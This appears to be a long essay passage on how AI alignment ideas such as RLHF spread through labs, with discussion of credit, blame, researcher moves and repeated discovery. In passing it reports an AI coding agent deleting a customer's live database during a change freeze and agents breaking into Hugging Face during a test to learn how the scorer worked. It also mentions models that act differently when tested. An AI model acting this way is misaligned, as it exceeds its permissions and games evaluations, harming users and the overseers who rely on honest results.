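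There is much better evidence for the link from Yudkowsky to the makers of RLHF. According to Ngo, Christiano had been active since 2010 on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, and Dario Amodei discussed AI with Yudkowsky in 2014. But much of this contact was disagreement. Christiano developed his approach partly by arguing, against MIRI, that people could align systems built with existing methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites Bostrom, then says that discussing accidents productively doesn't require such extreme scenarios. This resembles Butterfield's account of toleration, in which an argument produced a result that neither side had in mind.

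A commenter on the first post in Ngo's series, *What just happened?*, contributed early results to agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoners that MIRI pursued. The commenter doubts that this work has much connection to aligning the systems that labs are building now. People seldom play down their own field, so the comment is good evidence against the claim that MIRI's mathematics led directly to present methods.

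"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF for deep learning, states that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as earlier work by Riad Akrour and colleagues, which supports the mainstream lineage. Both that lineage and Kaufmann's are therefore partly right, because contact with Yudkowsky and LessWrong helps explain why Christiano and Amodei wanted such a method, and Akrour's work helps explain its design.

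### Blame needs the same evidence as credit

The alignment community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. In a 2026 retrospective, Ngo argues that it largely did the reverse, as its members pushed language models forward at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in the name of safety, including through the work behind ChatGPT. He isn't confident that this acceleration was bad for the world, but he argues that people who produce the opposite of what they promised, and whom nobody holds to account, should not have great power.

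Part of Ngo's case concerns the "overhang" argument. Its proponents say that if researchers hold back while chips improve, someone may later scale up a weak system suddenly, so it is safer to use up the easy progress now. Ngo says that people applied this argument to whatever they already wanted to work on and assumed that some other bottleneck would slow things down later. A commenter replies that proponents always accepted that dangerous systems would arrive earlier, and claimed only that progress would be slower after that. To take invented figures, early work might bring dangerous systems forward from 2034 to 2030 but stretch the next stage from six months to eighteen. An estimate that the work sped up their arrival by four years would be correct, but it would leave out the longer next stage, which the work's defenders claim as its benefit.

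Much of the argument in the comments is about what to compare the community with. One commenter thinks the claim that safety researchers made alignment worse should mean worse than if they had done nothing, and doubts that this is true. Another accepts this but compares them with a community that had refused to do capabilities work or join the labs, and finds it plausible that they did worse than such a community would have. Blame depends on the second comparison, because it concerns what people could reasonably have done instead, but the critic then has to show that the alternative was feasible. A commenter on the first post suggests that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race towards it.

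Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, makes a more practical objection. He accepts that he works much as Christiano and Jan Leike did, and that he should change course if they made things worse, but he wants the benefits counted too. Today's systems do far less damage than they could, and they write out their reasoning in language people can monitor. He also defends starting with RLHF, because a researcher who went straight to debate and saw it succeed could not tell whether the debate or the human ratings had helped.

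Ngo replies that most of the good surprises were luck, and that weighing these benefits would require counterfactuals that nobody can reliably evaluate. If so, the harms are uncertain for the same reason. One commenter estimates that the whole community sped up AI by two to four years at most, because other organisations were already increasing their computing power, but shows no calculation.

Ngo therefore rests his case mainly on a claim about motives, that researchers used weak arguments to justify what they already wanted to do. Documents from the time can test this. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs, had welcomed an early OpenAI paper on training models to summarise text from human feedback, because the researchers had expected that pushing a model too hard towards its learned score would make the summaries worse, and had measured when this happened. Ngo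 called this surprising, and said it might move him a little towards seeing RLHF as "a reasonable bet at the time". The symmetry rule also applies to critics. Ngo admits that fear and prestige distorted his judgment at OpenAI, but another commenter observes that criticising the field has also brought him status.

Claims of credit face the same difficulty. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter doubts that the safety organisation Redwood Research deserves much credit, since any firm that wants a reliable product has an incentive to do such work. Anyone who accepts this should also consider whether any firm that wanted a profitable chatbot would have built one anyway. A commenter on Ngo's essay calls it "a kind of accounting fraud" to treat the good effects of one's work as counterfactual and the bad ones as inevitable, though treating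 the bad effects as counterfactual and the good ones as inevitable would be equally wrong.

In a passage of *Empire of AI* that Ngo quotes, Karen Hao calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable". She argues that the enormous costs of its models and the race to build them could "only ever" have come from OpenAI, because of its billionaire founders and Sam Altman's gift for raising money. Ngo thinks she is wrong that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because she doesn't take the falling cost of computing seriously enough. He is probably right about the models, since Google released its language model BERT in 2018, before GPT-2. But the passage is mainly about the scale and the race, and cheaper chips alone don't explain why companies spent so much so soon. Hao's claim is still too strong, because another rich company might have made the same bet.

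### Credit for steps not taken

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, comments that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He writes that at a retreat in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think in and building better software around them. Its members saw these as easy ways to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about them and returned to theory. The group then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo answers that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more in the long run.

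A historian could give credit for restraint by estimating how long it delayed an idea, just as they could give credit for hastening one by estimating how much sooner it appeared. Restraint delays an idea only if nobody else is about to publish it. Google researchers published a paper on scratchpads in 2021 and one on prompting models to reason step by step in January 2022, so the Prague group's silence on that idea probably delayed it very little. Their silence may still be good evidence of the group's character, which is closer to what Ngo wants people to reward.

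Proving that someone held back an idea is hard, because anyone can claim to have done so after the idea succeeds. One commenter suggests posting a cryptographic hash of the idea, then revealing the idea after others publish it. Another considered doing this but decided that showing the idea was good would take too much writing, and perhaps experiments.

### Five problems followed forward

A historian can avoid some of these mistakes by starting from a dated list and following every item forward, including those that led to nothing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from June 2016, contains such a list.

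"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated side effects with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route. In the following years, Victoria Krakovna, Alexander Turner and others designed penalties for changing the surroundings unnecessarily. There is no public sign that labs train their assistants with such penalties. The problem came up again when assistants began to act for users. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Replit responded with an ordinary engineering measure, separating test databases from live ones.

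Reward hacking is now a standard topic in system cards. John Schulman, a co-author of the list, also studied it with Leo Gao and Jacob Hilton in 2022, when they measured how a model's answers get worse as it over-optimises a learned score.

In 2016, "scalable oversight" meant supervising an agent when people can check its work only occasionally. The 2017 RLHF paper fits that definition, since people compared less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. The term now usually means judging work that is too difficult for people to check, as it does for Marks's team. Ngo knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far.

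**Safe exploration** is the problem of letting an agent try things without doing damage. OpenAI released a set of test environments for it in 2019, with Amodei among the authors, but as labs turned to language models, the work continued mainly in robotics and control. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The case is also an example of reward hacking.

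**Unfamiliar conditions.** Statisticians had studied what happens when new data differ from the training data long before 2016, and the field has since grown independently of the list. In related work in 2022, Anthropic researchers found that a language model can often tell when its answer is likely to be wrong. Ngo singles out this work as interesting science.

All five problems turned out to matter. This suggests the authors had good judgment, but it is weak evidence of their influence, because engineers would have noticed a deleted database without having read the paper. The list also omits models that behave differently when they detect a test, which labs now check for. It largely sets aside deliberate misuse because the authors had chosen to write about accidents.

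Choosing this list is a little Whiggish, since it is the one that became famous. In July 2016 Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues at MIRI published "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", a list of eight problems that included how to penalize large side effects and how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Later work on either problem could therefore have started from either list, and a historian would need the drafts and references of the later papers to find out which.

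## Researchers who change employers as carriers of ideas

Job changes add to the evidence from drafts and reference lists about what somebody had read, because they show when a person who already knew the work arrived at a place that could use it. The date is usually public, in an announcement, an online profile or the affiliation on a paper. If the lab in the invented timeline tried the checker in February 2019 and the first member of the university group joined in April, the newcomer can't have prompted the trial.

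People also carry knowledge that nobody writes down. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins reported that none of the laboratories he studied had built a working copy of a new kind of laser from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. An engineer who has trained models on human ratings similarly knows which runs failed and how to word the instructions for raters.

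### Citations that follow people

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, looked for evidence that engineers in the semiconductor industry carry know-how between employers. They took highly cited patents and recorded where the later patents citing them came from. Firms in the same industry cluster together, so some local citation would occur even if neighbours learned nothing from each other. To allow for this, they compared the citing patents with others in the same technical class. They also reconstructed engineers' careers from patent records. Patents drew a larger share of their citations locally in regions where engineers often changed jobs without leaving, and a smaller share in regions where engineers often moved away. This fits the idea that know-how travels with engineers, but regions where engineers often change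 jobs may differ in other ways, such as having investors who back several firms at once.

Knowledge also flows back to the place a person left. Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale (2006) studied American patents from 1989 and 1990 by inventors who had moved. They estimated that the new patents received 50 per cent more citations from an inventor's former location than if the inventor had never lived there. Former colleagues evidently keep in touch, so a lab that loses a researcher may still learn from that person's later work.

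A move can also change the quality of someone's research, which makes citations to later work hard to interpret. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, avoided this problem by focusing on papers and patents that scientists had produced before they moved. Their sample was 9,483 elite American life scientists, of whom 2,894 moved to an academic institution at least fifty miles away between 1975 and 2004. They paired each mover's paper with a paper by a scientist who had not moved, published in the same journal and year and with a similar citation record up to the move. They matched 10,249 papers, about a quarter of the total. Since scientists who stayed had no destination, the researchers assigned each of them one at random from the movers' destinations.

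| What cites the scientist's earlier work | Change per year near the old institution | Change per year near the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing a paper | +0.026 (could be chance) | +0.069 |
| Patents citing a paper | −0.026 | +0.007 (could be chance) |
| Patents citing a patent | −0.121 | +0.041 |

An extra 0.069 citations a year is about one more citation per old paper every fourteen years, but few papers get many citations from any one place. By the end of the period, movers' old papers had more than twice as many citations at the destination as the matched papers had at their randomly chosen destinations. Academics at the scientist's old location kept citing the work, but inventors there cited the scientist's patents less. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that companies may need to talk to a scientist before they can turn the research into a product. The gain at the destination was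 about four times larger for papers published from 1995 onwards than for earlier ones, so the internet doesn't seem to have made location irrelevant.

These results apply only loosely to AI labs, because the researchers left out everyone who went from a university to a company.

### Hired for a direction already chosen

Citations to the scientists' papers at the destination began to rise two years before the scientists arrived. By the time of the move, the papers already averaged 0.62 citations there, compared with 0.36 for the matched papers at random destinations. The new institutions were evidently hiring people whose ideas they had started to use. The table's calculation subtracts the existing gap between each pair of papers but doesn't account for the gap already widening, so some of the 0.069 may have happened without the move.

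Historians of research agendas face the same problem. A lab that decides to pursue a method will look for people who know it, and their arrival will appear to start the work in an outsider's timeline. Historians therefore need to find moves that the destination lab did not arrange.

In April 1933 a German law forced "non-Aryan" civil servants, including Jewish professors, into retirement. In *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patenting in the fields of chemists who fled to the United States with that in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields.

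The émigrés did not spread across fields at random. Petra Moser's summary of the research for the Cato Institute lists several obstacles. Many of the most prominent chemists first took refuge in Britain. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. American universities accepted biochemists but not organic chemists. Moser and her co-authors therefore used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933 to predict where the émigrés' influence should appear. Chemists in 1920s Berlin did not choose their fields by guessing which ones American inventors would find productive a decade later. This method gave an increase of 71 per cent, which suggests that the obstacles had kept émigrés out of some of the most promising fields.

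Most of the increase came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields. People who had patented with an émigré became especially active after 1940, and their own collaborators stayed more productive into the 1960s. A historian who counts only what a newcomer built would miss most of an effect like this. But the 31 and 71 per cent are American gains, and the calculation doesn't include what the same chemists would have done had they stayed in Germany.

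Death also removes scientists from a field without anyone planning it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that outsiders then publish more in that field.

### Geoffrey Irving at DeepMind

Irving moved to DeepMind after working on human feedback at OpenAI. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which DeepMind described in a paper in September 2022. In a passage quoted in *What just happened?*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance at DeepMind". Richard Ngo, who worked there from 2018 to 2020, agrees that DeepMind needed Irving to make a real push towards language models.

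In Mallaby's account, Irving brought both an argument and confidential knowledge with him from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis thought that language had limited value because it lacked contact with the real world. Irving replied that language records the knowledge of people who do have that contact, and he reproduced a paper he had written on this at OpenAI. He also knew that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He wasn't free to say so, but a researcher who knows that something works can urge colleagues to try it without giving the reason.

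DeepMind staff had co-written the 2017 paper on human feedback, so Irving did not introduce the method to DeepMind. Ngo recalls working with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic in 2019 on training characters in a virtual world to follow instructions, part of a line of work that used imitation and human feedback. At most, Irving contributed the combination of human feedback with large language models.

Ngo also remembers, with a caveat about his memory, that the only language work at DeepMind in 2018 and 2019 took place in game-like environments. This is too strong, because in November 2019 Rae and three DeepMind colleagues published the Compressive Transformer, a language model tested on the text of whole books. Ngo had read Mallaby, and parts of Mallaby's story may come from Irving himself, whom Mallaby quotes elsewhere in the book. The two accounts therefore support each other less than they seem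 to.

The main rival explanation for Gopher is GPT-3. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and any rich lab that read it had a reason to build something similar. The date of DeepMind's first request for computing time for Gopher would help to separate the two explanations. If the request came before May, Irving's arrival explains it much better, but if it came later, both probably mattered. Either way, DeepMind without Irving would probably have started a large model within a year or so of GPT-3, so his move plausibly hastened the work by months.

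It is harder to tell whether DeepMind hired Irving for a direction it had already chosen. Mallaby describes him arguing against Hassabis, so the company as a whole had not chosen it. But Ngo writes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was sympathetic to the view that existing methods might soon lead to very capable AI. Someone there who already agreed with Irving may have wanted him as an ally.

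### Anthropic, Leike and the training programmes

Anthropic was founded by a group of people who left OpenAI. OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure in December 2020, and the new company introduced itself in May 2021. Its founders included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the research on scaling laws. Their earlier work explains how Anthropic learned to train large models, without any need to count citations. OpenAI kept this know-how too, and released its own instruction-following models in January 2022. Similarly, the academics whom elite scientists left behind went on citing their papers.

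Leike's first move, from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021, shows how easily a timeline can mislead. A year later OpenAI published InstructGPT, its work on training models to follow instructions, with Leike among the authors. But OpenAI had been publishing experiments on training language models with human feedback since 2019. Leike may have improved this work a great deal, but he can't have been the reason OpenAI started it.

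His second move is more informative. At OpenAI he co-led a team, announced in July 2023, that aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. He resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. By 2026, according to *What just happened?*, Anthropic was pushing hard to automate alignment research, and Ngo expects that Leike played a significant role. The dates are consistent with this, since Leike held the idea before he arrived. But a company whose models write good code would soon want to try them on its own research anyway. Anthropic's internal plans from before May 2024 would show whether it already wanted to.

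Training programmes move larger numbers of people into the field. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers, reported in 2025 that about 80 per cent of those who had finished before that year were working on AI safety. This figure counts careers and doesn't show which labs the graduates joined or what they did there. Most applicants also already want to work in the field, so some might have entered it without the programme.

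Graduates may also carry an agenda's methods without its reasons. One commenter on *What just happened?* doubts that the average MATS scholar knows the main arguments about existential risk well. Another says that Redwood Research had particular reasons for working on "control", research on safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get round them. This commenter says many junior researchers copied the work without understanding those reasons, and thinks much of their effort was wasted. If that is right, a historian who finds a MATS graduate on a lab's control team learns how the lab got its staff, but little about whether the original argument persuaded anyone.

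### Three labs that share one set of people

Between January and September 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each described an assistant trained with human feedback. Someone might conclude from this that the technique was bound to arise.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) shows the problem with treating labs as independent sources of an idea, since work on human feedback at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind can be traced back to it. Its coauthors Dario Amodei and Tom Brown went on to co-found Anthropic. Jan Leike moved to OpenAI, where he and Paul Christiano, another coauthor, both contributed to InstructGPT. Shane Legg and Miljan Martic, also coauthors, stayed at DeepMind, where they were joined by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked with Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI.

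Suppose a practice has a 90 per cent chance of appearing at any given lab if it was bound to arise, and a 30 per cent chance if it depended on a lucky start. Finding it at three unconnected labs multiplies the odds that it was bound to arise by 27 (3 × 3 × 3). If the second and third labs hired people from the first, they would probably have adopted the practice in either case, so the odds only triple.

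Shared staff also weaken the common argument that someone else would speed up AI anyway. Ngo argues that researchers at these companies used it to justify their work, when the likeliest "someone else" was another group of alignment researchers. But there were also developers outside the alignment community. The team behind LaMDA, a chatbot Google announced in May 2021, had little connection with alignment. Google's engineers improved LaMDA with people's ratings but did not use reinforcement learning, so it is better evidence that chatbots would have appeared anyway than that RLHF would have.

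### Comparing labs before and after an arrival

A historian can test a claim about the effect of new hires by comparing a lab that hired researchers from a particular agenda with a lab that hired none of them. Suppose several members of the university group join one lab in January 2018, and the historian counts the share of experiments at each lab that use a checker.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
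|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that hired from the group | 2% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| Lab that hired nobody from it | 2% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The average gap grows from 1.5 points before the arrivals to 8.5 afterwards, which suggests an effect of 7 points. But the gap had already widened by 3 points in 2017, before anyone moved. If it had kept widening at that rate, it would have reached 6 points in 2018 and 9 in 2019, so the arrivals account for only about 1 point in each year. Two years of earlier data give only a guess at the trend, so a historian should go back as far as the records allow.

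The comparison has other weaknesses. Few large labs have hired nobody from the alignment community, and the closest cases, such as some Chinese companies, differ in many other ways. Their engineers also read the published papers. If the second lab copies a method the first has described, the gap shrinks, and the comparison measures only what people add beyond their papers.

The most useful comparison may be with a lab that tried to hire the same person and failed. Both labs wanted the idea about equally, so a later difference between them is more likely to be due to the person. Offers are private, but an interviewer can ask the candidate who made them. Team closures also help, because the new employer does not choose when people become available, although it still chooses whom to hire. Ngo, for example, writes that he left OpenAI mainly because the company dissolved the team he worked with.

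## Repeated discovery, and whether a result would have come anyway

A lab that fails to hire a researcher may still get the researcher's idea if somebody else has it too. Multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams reach the same result independently, is evidence that somebody else would have had the idea. How much a second discovery proves depends partly on what counts as the same result, and partly on whether successful science had to turn out as it did, an older question that philosophers dispute.

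### Whether science could have gone another way

In "How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?" (2000), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would contain or imply the results that scientists actually reached. People who believe in inevitability say yes, while people who believe in contingency think a substantially different science could have succeeded just as well. Hacking's main example of contingency was Andrew Pickering's *Constructing Quarks* (1984), which argued that physicists could have developed a successful physics without quarks. Hacking leaned towards the middle position that the questions scientists find worth asking are contingent, but that once they pursue a question seriously, the world largely determines the answer.

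Léna Soler, Emiliano Trizio and Pickering collected the arguments in *Science as It Could Have Been* (2015). Believers in inevitability often challenge their opponents to produce an alternative science. Their opponents usually reply that this is unfair, because a rival physics would need the decades of work and money that went into the existing one. This reply is reasonable, but it leaves the case for contingency with little direct evidence.

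Quantum mechanics comes closest to being a case where scientists could have settled on a different theory. Louis de Broglie presented a theory in 1927 in which a wave guides particles along definite paths, and David Bohm revived it in 1952. It gives the same predictions as the standard theory for ordinary, slow-moving particles. The historian and physicist James Cushing argued in 1994 that physicists might well have adopted it first. But an engineer using either theory would have built the same transistor, so a technique can be coming anyway even when the choice of theory behind it was contingent.

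Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013) imagines that Charles Darwin drowned on the voyage of the *Beagle*. As Zhao summarises it, Bowler concludes that theories of evolution would still have appeared, but that the nineteenth-century versions would have made little or no use of natural selection. Robert Richards objected that someone else, such as Alfred Russel Wallace, would probably have developed a very similar theory. If so, Bowler's story breaks the minimal-rewrite rule, because it also requires changes to Darwin's contemporaries.

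Wallace sent Darwin an essay on natural selection in 1858, so Richards is right that the idea had a second source. But when the Linnean Society of London heard papers by both men that July, few people took much notice, and its president later remarked that the year had brought no striking discoveries. In 1859 Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, which drew on evidence he had gathered over twenty years, and people began to argue about natural selection. Bowler's case is therefore much stronger as a claim about when biologists would have taken up the idea than about whether anyone would have thought of it.

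Gregory Radick's *Disputed Inheritance* (2023) considers a smaller and later change to history. In the early 1900s, the Oxford zoologist W. F. R. Weldon objected to the new genetics based on Gregor Mendel's pea experiments. He showed that real peas vary continuously between yellow and green, and argued that the effect of an inherited factor depends on its surroundings. He died in 1906 with his book on inheritance unfinished. Radick argues that if Weldon had lived to publish it, biologists might have treated Mendel's tidy ratios as a special case. Radick and his colleagues also taught a genetics course along Weldon's lines, and students finished it believing less strongly that genes determine traits. The trial shows that such a course can work in a classroom, but not that laboratories would have chosen Weldon's approach over simple crosses that gave quick results.

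### Lists of repeated discoveries

In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently, including calculus, oxygen and the telephone. They argued that an invention needs able people and existing parts to combine. Since a large population always has able people, they reasoned, somebody will build a steamboat once boats and steam engines exist.

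In "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961), Robert Merton argued that multiple discoveries are the normal case, and that a discovery usually has only one discoverer because the first publication stopped the others. He pointed out that scientists hurry to publish because they expect rivals, and that Lord Kelvin found at least 32 of his own results in other people's work. Merton's argument is hard to test because it is consistent with both a result that has several discoverers and a result that has one. Testing it requires separate evidence that rivals existed and stopped work when the first result was published.

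Merton and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiples in detail. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce roughly the pattern they found. Suppose many people try to make each possible discovery, each with a small chance of success. The number who succeed, k, then follows a Poisson distribution with an average of μ:

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

Price set μ to 1 and imagined 1,000 possible discoveries.

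| Independent discoverers | Merton's count | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 |
| One | Not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five | 6 | 3 |
| Six or more | 11 | 1 |

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton extended this Poisson model using a list of 579 multiples. He estimated that the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, μ, was somewhat below one. On this view, multiples are no evidence that discoveries are inevitable, because the same model implies that more than a third of possible discoveries are never made. The model also gives a rough estimate of whether a discovery would have happened without a particular discoverer. If μ is 1, the chance that someone else would have made it is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent.

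That figure deserves little confidence, since nobody can count the cases in the first two rows of the table, where most of them fall. The last row also has far more cases than pure chance would produce, which suggests that some discoveries were much easier to make than others. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that pure chance fits the data less well than a model in which each discovery makes a repeat less likely because news of it spreads.

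### Whether the discoveries were the same

A bigger problem is that many listed pairs are not really the same discovery. In 1959 Thomas Kuhn examined one of the most famous multiples, the conservation of energy, and found twelve people who had grasped parts of it between 1830 and 1850, but few had said the same thing. In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed that a discovery should count as a multiple only if it was part of each discoverer's central message, rather than a side remark that later readers picked out.

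Whether two groups made the same discovery can depend on how the discovery is described. In the invented timeline, they did if it is described as the two-model arrangement, but not if it is described as the written objections.

"Idea Twins" (Michaël Bikard, 2020) describes a program that searches for papers that appeared at about the same time and that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same bracket. The method therefore relies on other scientists to judge whether two papers report the same discovery. It found several hundred simultaneous discoveries. These pairs allow good comparisons, for example between a company's paper and a university's paper on the same finding. But the method misses teams that gave up, because it only detects discoveries that both teams published.

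Structural biology gives a fuller view because researchers deposit the protein structures they work out in the Protein Data Bank before they publish. The bank usually keeps each structure confidential until the paper appears, so a second team that deposits a structure of the same protein before the first becomes public must have worked it out without seeing the first. In "Scooped!", Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used deposit and release dates to identify these races and compare the winners with the losers. The losing teams were only 2.5 per cent less likely to publish, but their papers received about 20 per cent fewer citations.

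In "Race to the Bottom", Hill and Stein found that proteins that looked more important beforehand attracted more competition, and that teams working on them finished sooner and did poorer work. Removing the winner of such a race would therefore delay the result only a little. Competing teams are probably scarcest on problems that few people yet think important, and alignment's funders have often described their own field that way.

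### Estimating the delay

A simple model turns rivals into months. Suppose that, without the first discoverer, others would make the discovery at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that nobody has made it after t years is e^(−λt), and adding up this chance over all future years gives

expected delay = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ.

If three other groups are working on a checker and each has a discovery rate of 0.2 a year, their combined rate λ is 0.6 and the expected delay is 1/0.6 years, or about 20 months. There is still a 17 per cent chance (e^(−1.8)) that none of them has a checker after three years. With six such groups, the expected delay is ten months.

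The hard part is estimating the rate λ. If a rival reached the same result six months after the first discoverer, the best single guess is that λ is 2 a year and the expected delay is six months. But with only one observation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected delay runs from about seven weeks to almost twenty years.

The rate at which others would make the same discovery may also change over time. Cheaper computing can make a technique easier every year, so that a discovery nobody could have made in 2015 takes a student a week in 2022. Using a field's average rate also understates the average delay when rates differ between discoveries. If half of a field's results have a rate of 2 a year and half have a rate of 0.05, the average delay before someone else finds a result is 10.25 years, while one divided by the average rate is about one year. Most of a field's counterfactual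 value may come from a few results that nobody else was close to.

### How publication hides the rivals

Publication stops rivals' projects, which biases estimates of how long a result would have taken without its first discoverer. Suppose rivals would have made each of 100 discoveries at a rate of 0.5 a year, so that the true expected delay is two years. If rivals hear of each discovery after three months and turn to other work, only about 12 of the 100 get a second discoverer (1 − e^(−0.125) is 0.12). The other 88 seem to have depended on one discoverer, although rivals would have made them too.

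If a historian looks back after ten years and counts all that time as a chance for rivals to succeed, 12 discoveries in about 881 combined years of waiting imply a delay of 73 years. Counting only the time before the rivals heard of the result reduces the waiting to about 23.5 years, and the estimate returns to two years. This correction requires knowing when the rivals heard, which is a good question to ask them in an interview.

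Secret discoveries avoid this bias because they can't discourage others from working on the same problem. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method in 1977. If Cocks had published, a historian might now credit the method to him alone and suppose that it would otherwise have taken decades to appear, when in fact it took four years.

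### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, uses a simple calculation to explain why this helps. A model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 90 per cent of the time solves the whole problem only about 59 per cent of the time. If writing the steps out raises the rate to 99 per cent a step, the model solves the problem 95 per cent of the time.

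According to Gwern, users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on it, discovered in July 2020 what is now called chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-3 failed at most multiplication, but it could succeed if the user set up a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely. Gwern lists several later rediscoveries, first by the volunteer research group EleutherAI and then by academic groups, who called it "scratchpad" or "chain-of-thought". Google researchers introduced the second name in a January 2022 paper.

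EleutherAI's work on *factored cognition* shows that an alignment idea could lead to a method much like chain-of-thought prompting. Factored cognition is the proposal to solve hard problems by dividing them into pieces small enough for people or models to handle reliably, and alignment researchers had hoped to use it to supervise capable systems. EleutherAI wanted early evidence that it could work with real models, so its researchers divided arithmetic problems into steps that GPT-3 could do. Dividing up a problem for a model is not quite the same as asking it to write out its reasoning, so Patinkin would probably have hesitated to call this the same discovery.

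If the EleutherAI work, Google's 2021 scratchpad paper and Google's 2022 chain-of-thought paper were all independent, the technique was rediscovered three times in the 18 months after July 2020. At that rate of two a year, removing any one discoverer would have delayed the technique by about six months. But EleutherAI's members may have read the enthusiasts' posts, and the two Google teams may have talked to each other. If only one rediscovery was independent, the estimated delay rises to 18 months.

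Neither figure applies to earlier years. Gwern describes the trick as something GPT-3 could do and GPT-2 could not, and users found it within weeks of getting access. The rate of discovery was therefore close to zero before June 2020 and high afterwards, so the release of GPT-3 explains the timing better than any discoverer's insight does. Some people who followed the work inside labs similarly say that asking a model to show its working is what anyone would try on maths problems, and that labs had often discussed it.

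Chain-of-thought prompting is an unusually clear case because the first discoverers did not stop the others. They posted on forums and social media, where academics could easily miss the posts and so continue their own projects. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the GPT-3 paper came out 19 months before the chain-of-thought paper, and takes this as a sign that a public model can be much more capable than people realise, though some users had realised this about GPT-3 within about two months of its paper.

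Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who studies how language models behave, knew of chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream. As he understands it, Janus did not publicise it widely for fear of speeding up AI. Like the Prague group's silence about scratchpads, this probably made little difference, since other users were already discussing the technique. Janus's silence could have delayed labs' use of the technique by at most about 18 months, the time between the first posts and the Google paper. The delay was probably much shorter, because the labs had shown little public interest in those posts.

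### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

Funders who want the greatest counterfactual effect should look for discoveries that no one else is close to making. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, started a collection of past examples in a 2024 forum thread, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*. He argued that people studying the predictable part of history should look at multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one person), but that researchers who want their own work to matter should learn from the opposite cases. His four tentative examples were Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on the germ theory of disease.

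At least two of the examples look weaker on inspection. Wentworth recalled that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics of special relativity twenty years before Einstein, and that nobody had come closer to understanding it in the meantime. But Lorentz published the equations in nearly final form in 1904, and Poincaré was working on them in 1905, the year of Einstein's paper. So others had about a year to understand the mathematics before Einstein did.

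Shannon published his theory in 1948, and Olivier Rioul and José Carlos Magossi (2014) found seven other people who published similar formulas that year for how much information a noisy channel can carry. None of the seven had his proof that codes can come arbitrarily close to that limit with almost no errors. Without Shannon, that proof might have come years later.

One reply in the thread explains why such claims are hard to check. A lone discovery is difficult to verify unless people neglected it for a long time afterwards, as they did Mendel's. But neglect also means that it had little effect. Several scientists reached Mendel's laws again in 1900, so he got the credit without having changed much. In the cases of Shannon and Einstein, quick acceptance may show that the field was ready, and rivals may have been close without ever publishing. The writer would find three kinds of evidence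 more convincing:

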